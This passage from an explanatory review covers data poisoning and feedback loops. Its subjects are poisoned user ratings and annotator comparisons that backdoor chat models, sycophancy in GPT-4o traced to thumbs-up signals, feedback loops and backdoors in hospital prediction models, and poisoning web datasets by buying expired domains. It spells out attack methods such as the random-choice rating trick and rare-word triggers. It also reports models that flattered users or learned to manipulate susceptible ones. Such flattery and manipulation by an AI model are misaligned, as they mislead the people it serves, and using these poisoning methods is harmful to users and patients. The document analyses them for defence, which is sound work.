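*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons why people in the field have considered users' ratings low-risk. Ratings from many honest users should outweigh those from one dishonest user. Preference tuning was thought to change a model's tone and style but not its knowledge. And users can't write the responses, so someone who wants the assistant to spread a false claim can't upvote it until the assistant makes it.

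Few users rate messages, which weakens the dilution argument. In Meta's data, a message with a heart was about a hundred times as likely to enter the training set as a message without one. The million examples contained about 100,000 hearts, so an attacker who got 1,000 hearts into the set would have supplied about 1% of them, regardless of how many people used the chatbot without rating it.

### Getting the model to write the poison

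Hillel and colleagues found a way around the limit on writing responses. The attacker's prompt contains a true statement and a false one, and asks the model to pick one at random and repeat it. The attacker then gives a thumbs-up if the model repeats the false statement and a thumbs-down if it repeats the true one.

A random choice works best because of how training adjusts probabilities. Suppose the model picks the false statement with probability $p$, and that training controls the choice through a single number $a$, with $p = 1/(1+e^{-a})$. A thumbs-up on the false statement then pushes $a$ up in proportion to $1-p$. If $p$ is already close to 1, the rating teaches the model almost nothing. But the attacker can give that thumbs-up only when the false statement appears, which happens with probability $p$, so the average push per attempt is

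$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 1/2$, where it equals 0.25. At $p = 0.01$, it is about 0.01, so the attacker would need about 25 times as many attempts. If the attacker also gives the true statement a thumbs-down when it appears, the push doubles and the best value of $p$ stays the same.

Hillel and colleagues also mention that the ratio in the KTO formula is close to 1 for these prompts. But when training starts, the ratio is exactly 1 for every response to every prompt, so a ratio close to 1 doesn't explain why these prompts work better than others.

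Models do choose more or less at random when asked to. OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the attacker's statement in 43% of 150 responses. Two open models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen 2.5 and Zephyr, gave it 47% and 68% of the time, sometimes with other text around it.

The attacker also needs what the model learns to carry over to ordinary conversations, where nobody asks for a random choice. Hillel and colleagues therefore tried ending the prompt with an ordinary question about the subject, so that the model would associate the false statement with that question.

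### How well it worked

In most of the tests, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated responses, 10% of them poisoned and the rest from a public collection. They put the poisoned ratings straight into the data set instead of submitting them through a live service. They tried to teach the model about an invented animal, make it treat false financial headlines as true, and make it write code that skips the check on a website's security certificate. For comparison, they wrote training examples about the animal directly, as someone with access to the training data could. The table shows how often, in percent, the trained model gave the attacker's answer.

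| Attack | Choosing between two answers | Answering freely |
|---|---|---|
| Invented animal, written directly into the data | 97 | 93 |
| Invented animal, random choice only | 51 | little or no effect |
| Invented animal, random choice plus question | 65 | little or no effect |
| False financial news | 81 | little or no effect |
| Insecure code | 53 | 60 |

Before the attack, the model chose the false statement about the animal 5% of the time, so the rise to 65% is large. But there were only two options, so a model that guessed would choose the false one half the time. A score of 51% could mean that the model had become unsure whether the animal exists, not that it believed in it. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so that test would not have revealed the attack.

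The most worrying result is that adding clean ratings did little to weaken the attack. With 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poison. The number of poisoned ratings therefore mattered more than their proportion, as it did in pretraining experiments where about 250 poisoned documents were enough. Hillel and colleagues suggest this happens because the poisoned ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings concern other subjects and don't counteract them. That explanation is plausible for an obscure claim, but less so for a subject that many honest users ask about and rate.

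When the model answered freely, the false claims barely appeared, even in data sets of 1,000 to 5,000 ratings with up to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them poisoned, the claims appeared in 16% of answers, but an attacker could not expect to supply half of a large service's ratings. Insecure code was much easier to teach, perhaps because the model had already been trained on plenty of it and the ratings only had to make it more likely. This attack may therefore be more dangerous for reinforcing bad behavior a model has already learned than for teaching it new falsehoods.

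The training method also mattered. When Hillel and colleagues replaced KTO with DPO and kept 10% of the data poisoned, they reported 11% for the two-answer questions about the animal and 5% for free-form answers. They call these effects comparable to KTO's, but 11% is far below the 65% reported with KTO.

All the trained models were small and had none of the safeguards that a commercial service might add. The assistant was also trained directly on the ratings, without a reward model or any other signals. Earlier research on dishonest annotators suggests that a reward model can make a considerable difference.

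### When annotators poison the comparisons

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator. In the procedure they modelled, an annotator writes a prompt, sees two responses and picks the less harmful one. The attacker instead writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds a trigger to them and picks the more harmful response. Like the user in *LLM Hypnosis*, the attacker controls the prompt and the rating but not the responses. The aim is a backdoor that makes the finished assistant comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

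The simulated attack changed some of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in a public data set. The table shows how often (in percent) a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the less harmful response higher.

| Comparisons poisoned | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.1 | 73.3 |
| 0.5% | 74.5 | 42.5 |
| 5% | 74.4 | 28.2 |
| 10% | 74.1 | 27.2 |

With just 212 poisoned comparisons, the reward model usually scored the harmful response higher when the trigger was present. But the backdoor did not reliably reach the assistant until about 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,000, were poisoned. In the last stage of training, the assistant writes new responses and the reward model scores them, so the attacker can no longer intervene. The assistant must produce a harmful response to a prompt with the trigger before it can be rewarded for one, and this seldom happens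 when there are few such prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that the process tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

At 3% poisoning, the attack worked only if training went through the prompts twice or if all the poison concerned one topic, such as murder. A single-topic backdoor had little effect on other topics. At 5%, the attack worked on topics the poison had never covered, in assistants with 7 billion parameters and in those with 13 billion.

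These results assume that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the last stage. With fresh prompts, the assistant would rarely encounter the trigger. A service that trains a reward model first may therefore be harder to attack than the tests in *LLM Hypnosis* suggest, because KTO and DPO lack this obstacle. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors in Large Language Model Alignment*, Baumann (2024) tried Rando and Tramèr's attack on KTO, DPO and two related methods, and questioned how robust they are.

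In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) let the attacker control the responses as well. In one attack, they used a language model to rewrite the preferred responses to mention a company or a political subject, and added a trigger to the prompts. They poisoned 3% of the comparisons and trained 22 open models with DPO. Averaged over four subjects, the trigger increased mentions by less than 1 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the increase was 8 points for the smallest model and 78 for one with 14 billion parameters, while in the Yi 1.5 family the larger model was more resistant.

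Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate $r$. For the carmaker Tesla and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, the share $f$ of responses that mentioned the company closely followed

$$\log f = 143\,r - 7.4$$

Their formula suggests that a little poison has little effect, although they conclude that it can change a model's behaviour dramatically. Without poison, the mentions appear in 0.06% of responses, and each extra percentage point of poison multiplies that figure by about four. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, they appear in only 0.07% of responses, and at 3% they appear in about 4.5%.

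The choice of trigger made a bigger difference. That Llama model's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points when the trigger was an everyday sentence and by 97 when it was a word that didn't fit the conversation. Like the sticker on a road sign, an odd word almost never occurs in clean training data. Triggers that were not in the poisoned data could also activate a backdoor. Models trained to be less helpful when a prompt gave the year as 2024 or 2025 were also less helpful when it gave 2026 or 2027.

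In a second attack, Fu and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected responses in 5% of the comparisons, choosing pairs of similar overall quality to make the swaps hard to notice. The attack reduced helpfulness far more than honesty.

Models learn to prefer a response more easily than they learn to write one. *LLM Hypnosis* found this difference between questions with two answers to choose from and questions answered freely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports that a preference models learned from poisoned pairs carried over only partly to what they wrote.

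### Trouble without an attacker

Ordinary users' ratings can distort a model too. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, made them angrier and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

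The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and more recent data. OpenAI did not publish a test that separated the effects of these changes, so the ratings are a likely but unproven cause.

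Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. But the automatic tests, none of which measured flattery, had good results, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI released it based on that trial. The trial was a poor check on a model trained to please users, because it relied on much the same kind of approval as the training.

The episode shows that ratings can noticeably change a large commercial model. The flattery probably reflected a tendency shared by a great many users, so the episode isn't evidence that a few accounts could have the same effect.

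Meta had a similar problem when it trained a chat model on users' heart reactions. In a live test, Han, Chen and colleagues tried two weights for the heart score. The lower weight increased hearts by 9.7% and the higher one by 28%, but helpfulness and safety scores fell. People often use a heart to end a conversation, and with too much weight on hearts the model began saying goodbye and sending love. The reward model also penalised justified refusals, because users rarely reward a refusal.

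Some users praise a model for misbehaving. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback in two large collections of real conversations. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and users tended to praise the model when it answered an improper request. In one collection, many of these users were trying to get around the model's safety training. A developer who trained on their praise would be teaching the model to comply with such requests, even though the users probably weren't trying to change later versions.

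Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, explain why another team at Meta stopped short of training directly on such signals. They developed 15 versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation, give a thumbs-up and so on. They found four problems:

- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the model asked a useful question and gave it only after the final answer, so the reward model favoured long answers over questions.
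- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when people exchange thanks and compliments, so the reward model favoured flattery.
- Some activities, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so the reward model could score well by recognising the activity and ignoring the quality of the response.
- The reward model paid too much attention to the user's mood earlier in the conversation.

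In all four cases, the reward model can predict ratings fairly well while still rewarding the wrong things, and an assistant trained to maximise its score will exploit the error. Nie and colleagues judged the signals unsuitable for that kind of training. They used two of them, continuing the conversation and giving a thumbs-up, as extra scores to rank candidate responses, and added the best responses to the training data. Their main reward came from trained annotators.

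Trusting a reward model too far remained a danger. For the twelfth version, a reward model trained on user conversations rated the new model's responses above the old one's 70.7% of the time, while one trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In live use, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team has since treated a rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two reward models, as a warning.

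### Possible defences

Researchers have tested few defences against dishonest ratings. An obvious one is to limit how many ratings each account can contribute, much as Bursztein recommends for spam reports, but Hillel and colleagues did not test this. If 100 ratings are enough, a limit of five per account would force the attacker to use 20 accounts. That is not a serious obstacle, given how easily attackers create fake accounts for recommenders. The limit also has to be a fixed number, because a percentage would allow more ratings as the dataset grows. Nie and colleagues let no single character supply more than 3% of their conversations, to keep the data varied. In a set of 10,000 ratings, a 3% limit would still allow 300 from one attacker.

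A developer could also filter out contrived prompts. A request to choose between two given sentences is easy to recognise, and the developer would lose little by ignoring ratings of the responses, because a response copied from the prompt reveals little about the model's knowledge. Nie and colleagues already remove near-duplicate prompts to avoid repetition. This might catch an attacker who sends the same request hundreds of times, but they did not test it against poisoning. An attacker could also vary the wording, which in *LLM Hypnosis* did not weaken the attack and made it slightly stronger for free answers. The insecure code would be harder to filter, because the prompt only mentions the unsafe setting and the model writes the program.

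Han, Chen and colleagues tried filtering ratings at Meta with a safety classifier, removing those that might teach the model to comply with harmful requests. This hardly reduced the reward model's bias against refusals, so they went back to using nearly all the ratings, including hostile ones, and relied on the separate safety score. They did not test the filter against a coordinated attack.

Paid raters could check what users have upvoted, but they would need the right instructions. If a prompt asks for one of two sentences and the model repeats one of them, a rater who judges only whether the model did what the user asked would approve. It would be safer to ask the model the underlying question without the user's prompt and rate the new answer. Rando and Tramèr suggest, but did not test, a similar safeguard for annotators, in which one person writes the prompt and another rates the responses.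 A dishonest annotator could still plant the trigger in prompts but could no longer choose the harmful response.

Researchers have tested letting outside annotators overrule users, though without an attacker. *Targeted Manipulation and Deception Emerge in LLMs Trained on User Feedback* reports that models trained on simulated approval learned to manipulate the most susceptible users. The annotators' veto reduced or removed this behaviour in some settings but made it subtler and harder to detect in others.

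Changing the training method has not solved the problem either. Fu and colleagues tested a version of DPO designed to tolerate wrong labels against their swapped comparisons. When the trigger was present, a quality score fell by an average of 28.6 points, compared with 30.0 for ordinary DPO. Another method, IPO, reduced the drop to 22.7 points, but the model's behaviour without the trigger also changed more. Methods that tolerate wrong labels generally assume the errors are random, whereas an attacker's errors all favour the same behaviour.

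## Hospital prediction models retrained on patient records

A hospital prediction model, like a chat assistant trained on ratings, can learn from the results of its own output. Hospitals use these models to warn staff that a patient is likely to develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), suffer kidney damage or die. The models learn from electronic health records, which contain patients' test results, treatments and outcomes. When a warning leads doctors to change a patient's treatment, the outcome may change too, and the next version of the model learns from it. The records can therefore mislead the model even if every entry is true and nobody is attacking it.

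### When treatment changes the record

Suppose 1,000 patients a year arrive with the same mix of low blood pressure and abnormal blood tests, and 300 of them die under ordinary care. A model trained on their records estimates the risk of death at 30%. The hospital sets it to raise an alert at 20% or more, and doctors respond with earlier treatment that halves the deaths. If the hospital retrains on only the latest year's records, the new model estimates the risk at 15% and raises no alert. Doctors return to ordinary care, and deaths return to 300 a year. Retraining on the records from all years makes this less frequent but doesn't prevent it.

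| Year | Deaths, if trained on latest year | Risk learned | Deaths, if trained on all years | Risk learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no model) | 300 | 30% | 300 | 30% |
| 1 | 150 | 15% | 150 | 22.5% |
| 2 | 300 | 30% | 150 | 20.0% |
| 3 | 150 | 15% | 150 | 18.8% |
| 4 | 300 | 30% | 300 | 21.0% |
| 5 | 150 | 15% | 150 | 20.0% |

Over the five years with a model, 1,050 patients die in the first case and 900 in the second, compared with 750 if the hospital had never retrained the model. The retrained models estimate the risk for patients who mostly get early treatment, but the hospital needs to know the risk without that treatment.

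Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They point out that the original model also starts to look inaccurate. It predicted that 30% of patients would die, but only 15% did because using the model saved lives, so a hospital might abandon it.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated this loop with data from 130,000 patients in two hospital systems. Their main test used records from MIMIC-IV, a public database from a Boston hospital, and a model that predicts death in intensive care. They split the records into ten periods, trained the model on one period and assumed that a fixed share of its correct alerts in the next period saved the patient. They changed those patients' recorded outcomes from death to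 survival, then retrained the model. After each retraining, they reset the alert threshold to catch 90% of deaths.

When only 5% of correct alerts saved a patient, one retraining raised the share of survivors who got a false alarm from 56% to 73%. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk. Part of the damage may come from neglect, because the simulation also turned 1% of the survivors without an alert into deaths. If a tenth of patients die, this neglect changes about 4 outcomes per 1,000 patients, roughly as many as the successful alerts do. However, Vaid and colleagues say that retraining also did harm with little or no neglect.

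One model can also contaminate the training data for another. Preventing kidney damage prevents some deaths, so a successful kidney model changes the records a hospital might later use to train its first mortality model. In a second simulation, half of the correct kidney alerts worked, and 185 of 1,074 deaths disappeared from the training data. The share of survivors whom the new mortality model falsely flagged rose from 37% to 46%.

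### When a false alarm comes true

A prediction can also bring about the outcome it predicts. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for certain transplant patients with failing lungs. The hospital offers an artificial lung only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so these patients go without it and die. After retraining, the model estimates a 0% chance for similar patients. Even if the artificial lung improves, the records will never contain evidence that it could save them.

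Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated this second loop on 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted death and the doctor trusted it, the simulation recorded a death. False alarms became more common with each update, especially when the updates used only recent records. In one test, a model not updated since 1997 outperformed one updated every year. The loop was slower when doctors trusted the model less.

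Adam and colleagues describe this as a worst case. If the model were trusted completely and gave false alarms for 20% of survivors, 1,000 patients would have 280 recorded deaths instead of 100, which any hospital would notice. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic neglect and rigid obedience to wrong predictions. In practice, the loop is more likely to matter for small groups of patients, such as those in the transplant example.

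AUC, a standard measure of accuracy, can fail to show the problem. It is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so it depends only on how the model ranks patients. This is why AUC stayed stable in one of Adam and colleagues' tests while false alarms kept increasing. If the predicted risks for three patients rise from 10%, 20% and 40% to 30%, 50% and 80%, their order is the same, but with a threshold of 35%, two of them trigger an alert instead of one.

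*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can harm patients while remaining accurate after deployment. A decline in its ability to distinguish high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign that it is helping them. A hospital therefore can't tell from accuracy alone whether a model is helping or harming patients.

Theory offers some hope that retraining won't go badly wrong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proved that if part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model, suitably restrained retraining converges to the direction of that part. In a simple linear model, the direction determines how the model ranks patients. But the predicted risk also depends on the size of the parameters, and a hospital needs accurate risk levels to decide when to raise an alert.

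### Breaking the loop

The simplest remedy is to record which predictions staff acted on and leave those patients out of the next training set. In Adam and colleagues' simulation, dropping every new record that the model had flagged worked almost as well as removing only the incorrect records. But in Vaid and colleagues' study, neither dropping the treated patients nor marking them in the data corrected the rise in false alarms. Dropping treated patients also removes many of the sickest patients, who are already rare in the data.

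Balcarcel and colleagues favour models that estimate a patient's risk separately for each possible treatment. Such models need enough similar patients who received different treatments, and there may be too few if doctors treat almost everyone with an alert. They also recommend trials in which randomly chosen units or hospitals work without the model. These would supply records that the model hasn't influenced, but if the alerts work, withholding them would harm patients. In the example above, withholding alerts from 100 of the 1,000 patients would lead to about 15 more deaths a year, and the resulting estimate of untreated risk would still have a standard error of nearly five percentage points.

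An attacker could exploit the loop. After year 1, a hospital that retrains on all its records has 450 deaths among 2,000 of these patients. An insider who changed 51 of the deaths to survivals would bring the risk below 20% and switch off the alert. If early treatment had saved nobody, there would have been 600 deaths, and the insider would have needed to change 201. Deaths are hard to falsify because other offices record them too, but a diagnosis such as sepsis may be easier. Staff might also attribute the altered model to ordinary changes in patients or treatment.

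### Backdoors in records and scans

A backdoor can be planted without a retraining loop. In *Machine Learning with Electronic Health Records is vulnerable to Backdoor Trigger Attacks*, Joe, Mehra and colleagues (2021) planted one in models that use data from a patient's first 48 hours in intensive care to predict death. The data covered 17 measurements, such as temperature and oxygen level, for 21,139 patients. Their trigger was a set of small changes to these measurements over the 48 hours.

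Random changes would have looked suspicious, since an adult's height doesn't vary from hour to hour. Joe and colleagues therefore matched the changes to the way each measurement normally varies. If $t$ is the list of 48 changes to one measurement, they defined its size as

$$\sqrt{t^\top C^{-1} t}$$

where $C$ describes how that measurement's hourly values vary together. A change that goes against the normal pattern has a large size even if the numbers are small. They limited the size to 2, compared with an average of about 6.9 for random noise, and left missing values missing. The attack could raise or lower the predicted risk and hardly affected performance on ordinary patients. But the attacker also has to alter the later patient's readings, which would require access to the record system or a monitoring device.

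Models that read clinical text are vulnerable too. *BadCLM* (2024) describes a backdoor in a language model that predicts whether patients will die in hospital. The trigger switched predictions from "death" to "alive", or the reverse, about 90% of the time, and the model was about 89% accurate on records without the trigger.

In *Explainability Matters*, Nwadike, Miyawaki and colleagues (2021) put a small black square on chest X-rays. In *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection in Healthcare Imaging*, Tamang (2026) used a bright square on X-rays of only 28 by 28 pixels.

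| Experiment | Data set | Share poisoned | Number poisoned | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe and colleagues | 21,139 patients | up to 5% | up to 1,057 | about 97% |
| Nwadike and colleagues | 112,120 X-rays | 40% | up to 44,848 | over 99% |
| Tamang | 4,708 X-rays | 1% | 47 | 98.9% |

The first two counts are upper limits, because the researchers kept part of the data for testing. Nwadike and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence of how much poison an attacker needs, since few attackers could mark 40% of a hospital's X-rays. Their measure of success was also generous, because even a clean network put up to 57% of marked X-rays in the attacker's class by the looser of their two standards, and up to 27% by the stricter one.

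They also tested a possible defence, a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect the prediction. In their example, the hot area moved from the lungs to the black square. A radiologist might notice this, unless the attacker put the mark where a doctor would expect to find disease.

Tamang tested activation clustering and spectral signatures, two of the defences described earlier for image classifiers. Clustering found at least 99.5% of the poisoned X-rays and flagged nothing in the clean data. It failed completely on CIFAR-10, a set of everyday pictures, when 10% of the data was poisoned. Tamang's version flags the smaller group in a class only if it makes up at most 35% of the class, and the 5,000 poisoned pictures added to a class of 5,000 made up 50%. This limit caused the failure, rather than the kind of picture, so the same thing could happen with a rare disease. If a hospital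 has 100 genuine scans of a rare cancer and an attacker adds 60 poisoned ones, the poisoned scans would make up 37.5% of the class and escape the check.

### Training across hospitals without pooling records

One hospital may have too few patients with a rare disease to train a good model. In federated learning, several hospitals train a shared model while each keeps its own records. A central server sends out the current model, each hospital trains it on local data, and the hospitals send back the changes to its parameters. The server then combines them:

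$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta_k$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the change from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is its number of patients and $n$ is the total.

Each change a hospital sends is a long list of numbers that mixes the effects of thousands of patients, so the server can't trace it to a suspicious scan. Privacy protections may also stop the server from inspecting each hospital's changes separately. Every hospital has the same model, so if someone later finds a backdoor, the location of the errors doesn't show which hospital it came from.

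When 50 hospitals of equal size train a shared model, each has a fiftieth of the influence, but a dishonest one can send changes to the model that are 50 times too large. The server can limit the size of the changes or use their median instead of their average. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, warn that an attacker can get around such rules by keeping the changes within the normal range. Strict rules could also hurt honest hospitals. A cancer centre is worth including because its patients are unusual, but this also makes the changes it sends unusual.

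This account of the risk is plausible, but Abtahi and colleagues did not test an attack on a network of hospitals. They cite a success rate of at least 60% from 250 poisoned examples in federated training, but the 2023 paper they credit, by Wan and colleagues, is about instruction tuning and did not study federated learning.

### How many samples, and how long to detect them?

Abtahi and colleagues used 41 security studies to build eight attack scenarios. They rated their confidence in each scenario and estimated how long detection would take.

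| Scenario | Estimated delay | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray model misses pneumonia in certain groups | 6–12 months | medium |
| Clinical assistant favours certain drugs | 6–12 months | medium |
| Scheduling agent favours certain surgeons or clinics | 3–6 months | medium |
| One hospital corrupts a federated cancer model | over 1 year | medium |
| Fake patients give scripted histories to AI note-takers | over 1 year, or never | low |
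| Altered records bias organ allocation | 3–5 years | low |
| Altered records bias triage in a crisis | over 1 year | low |
| A vendor's base model contains a backdoor | over 1 year | medium |

They reserved "high" confidence for scenarios directly supported by health-care experiments, and none of the eight qualified. They report no confirmed case of anyone poisoning a clinical model. In Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said no when an interviewer asked whether such attacks were currently happening.

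The delays are expert judgements, not measurements. The paper's summary gives a common range of 6 to 12 months, but only two of the eight scenarios have that estimate and five have longer ones. Long delays are believable because hospital models can perform badly without any attack, so a few extra misses caused by an attacker would be hard to notice. According to *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an outside test of a sepsis model in use at hundreds of American hospitals found that it missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

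The best-known claim in the paper by Abtahi and colleagues is that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise health-care AI, regardless of the size of the data set. The figures come mostly from general experiments, and some don't match their sources. The paper cites *BadNets*, by Gu and colleagues, as evidence that 200 to 400 images are enough whether a network trains on 10,000 images or a million, but *BadNets* contains no such comparison. For clinical assistants, Abtahi and colleagues give a range of 100 to 250 samples and cite Rando and Tramèr, whose backdoor reached the assistant reliably only with more than 2,000 poisoned samples.

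Tamang's 47 X-rays show that a small number of poisoned examples can be enough in a small data set. None of the medical experiments above tested whether the same number would be enough in a larger one, which would require enlarging the data set while keeping the number of poisoned examples fixed. The claim that it would be enough is most plausible for a backdoor with a rare trigger.

The pneumonia scenario, in which 250 to 300 poisoned images among a million make the model fail for a demographic group, is much less plausible. If the group accounts for 10% of the images and 5% of those show pneumonia, the model also learns from 5,000 correctly labelled images of the cases the attacker wants it to miss. The attacker would probably need far more poisoned images, or a trigger that combines membership of the group with a rare mark.

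As a defence, Abtahi and colleagues propose running several different models, including earlier versions of the same one, and investigating when the models start to disagree about a particular group of patients. They have not tested this against poisoning. A treatment loop would also make a retrained model disagree with its predecessor, so staff would have to find out whether the loop or poisoning was the cause.

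### Privacy and the search for poison

Privacy rules limit who can open, copy and combine patients' records. These limits protect patients and reduce the number of people who could tamper with the data. They also make it harder to compare records across patients and hospitals, and such comparisons may be the only way to detect a pattern of tampering.

In the fake-patient scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. AI note-takers write down what they say, and the hospital later trains other models on the notes. Each visit looks normal and each clinic would see only a few of the fake patients, so an investigator would have to search for similar stories across many patients.

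Abtahi and colleagues call this a legal paradox, but by their own reading, HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, and the European Union's GDPR both allow some analysis for running a health service or keeping it secure. Many hospitals still avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records because they fear breaking the rules. A hospital would need a documented purpose and a formal monitoring procedure, which take work but are possible to set up.

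Hospitals can run some checks without sharing patient records. For example, each hospital could count how often the model missed pneumonia in each group of patients and share only the totals. Two extra misses at one hospital mean little, but two at each of 50 hospitals add up to 100. The combined totals could reveal a fault that affects a whole group, but not a backdoor that the attacker uses on a handful of patients. For very rare diseases, even the totals might identify someone.

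The European Union will soon have to make such choices on a large scale. Its European Health Data Space is meant to connect health data from 27 countries, and the European Commission has until March 2027 to adopt the detailed rules. Abtahi and colleagues want the rules to include security tests and safeguards against dishonest participants.

### Approving a model that will change

Medical regulators traditionally approve a fixed product, which doesn't suit a model that its maker keeps retraining. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer describes its intended changes in the original application, and the FDA reviews them along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application for each one, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025) explain in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. Changes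 outside the plan may still need a new application. The FDA issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), and the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

A plan has three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, measure its performance and release the update. It should also keep test data separate from training data. These requirements help protect against careless labelling and unrepresentative data. They protect less against a treatment loop, because training and test records can be separate and accurate but still affected by the same alerts. A model with a backdoor would also pass ordinary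 performance tests.

Abtahi and colleagues say that the FDA's approach focuses on declining performance rather than resistance to attack. They want manufacturers to test for poisoning before approval. The FDA's separate draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices does list data poisoning as a security threat. Tamang notes that an American coalition of more than 400 health-care organisations also named model poisoning as a threat in November 2025, but its guidance is not law.

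A change control plan could require the manufacturer to test every update on two sets of patient records. A recent set would show whether the model had kept up with changes in care. A set from before the model's launch, like the fixed test set that Bursztein recommends for spam filters, would show whether it still recognised patients who were in danger before the alerts began.

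## How planted text gets into web-scale training sets

Anyone can add text to the public web pages used in pretraining, whereas tampering with hospital records requires access to a hospital's systems. But developers discard much of what they collect, so a posted text may never be used to train a model.

Building a training set starts with a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many developers use Common Crawl, a public archive that releases about 2 billion pages a month, according to DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026). Other software reduces each page to plain text, leaving out menus and similar clutter. Filters then remove duplicates and any pages that come from blocked sites, are in the wrong language, or have too little text or too much repetition. Finally, a small classifier scores the remaining pages for quality, and the developer keeps those above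 a threshold.

The simplest way to plant text is to publish a website and hope that a crawler saves it. An attacker is more likely to succeed by buying a site that a data set already lists, or by editing an encyclopedia just before someone copies it. Commenting on other people's pages reaches much more of the web, but the attacker can't tell which comments will end up in the data.

### Buying addresses that a data set already lists

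Some image data sets list only the web address and caption of each image. This saves storage and avoids copyright and privacy problems. Users download the images from the original sites, perhaps years after the maintainers made the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that the images may have changed by then, and that most of these data sets gave users no way to check.

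Some image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, so an attacker can change the images by buying a domain that hosts them. Owners lease domain names, and when they stop paying, anyone can register the name and put new files at the old addresses. The captions stay the same because they are stored in the list, but the attacker can choose domains whose images have useful captions.

In 2022, Carlini and colleagues looked up the domains in ten data sets and worked out how much of each data set an attacker could control by buying domains. The table shows five of the data sets.

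| Data set | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 would buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.1 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought expired domains hosting 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older lists of image URLs tend to contain more expired domains, but new lists are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to build, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have bought expired domains hosting 0.1% of it for $1,000.

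The attack only affects people who download the images after the attacker buys the domains, so the researchers checked how many people were still downloading them. They bought six expired domains from each data set, logged every request and answered it with an error message. To exclude ordinary crawlers, they counted a visitor only if it requested at least 90% of the listed images they controlled and at least half of its requests were for those images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate test on their own copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 images was enough to make a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

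The researchers found no sign that anyone had carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original images for comparison, one domain had a new owner and new images, but these were advertisements. They searched LAION-400M less thoroughly. More than 175 million of its images had changed in some way, and they inspected only a few thousand of the domains involved, so they could have missed a small attack.

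After the researchers warned the maintainers, six of the data sets added hashes, digital fingerprints of the original files. The most popular download program, which made about three-quarters of the requests in the log, gained an option to check them. However, three data sets published after the paper first appeared came without hashes.

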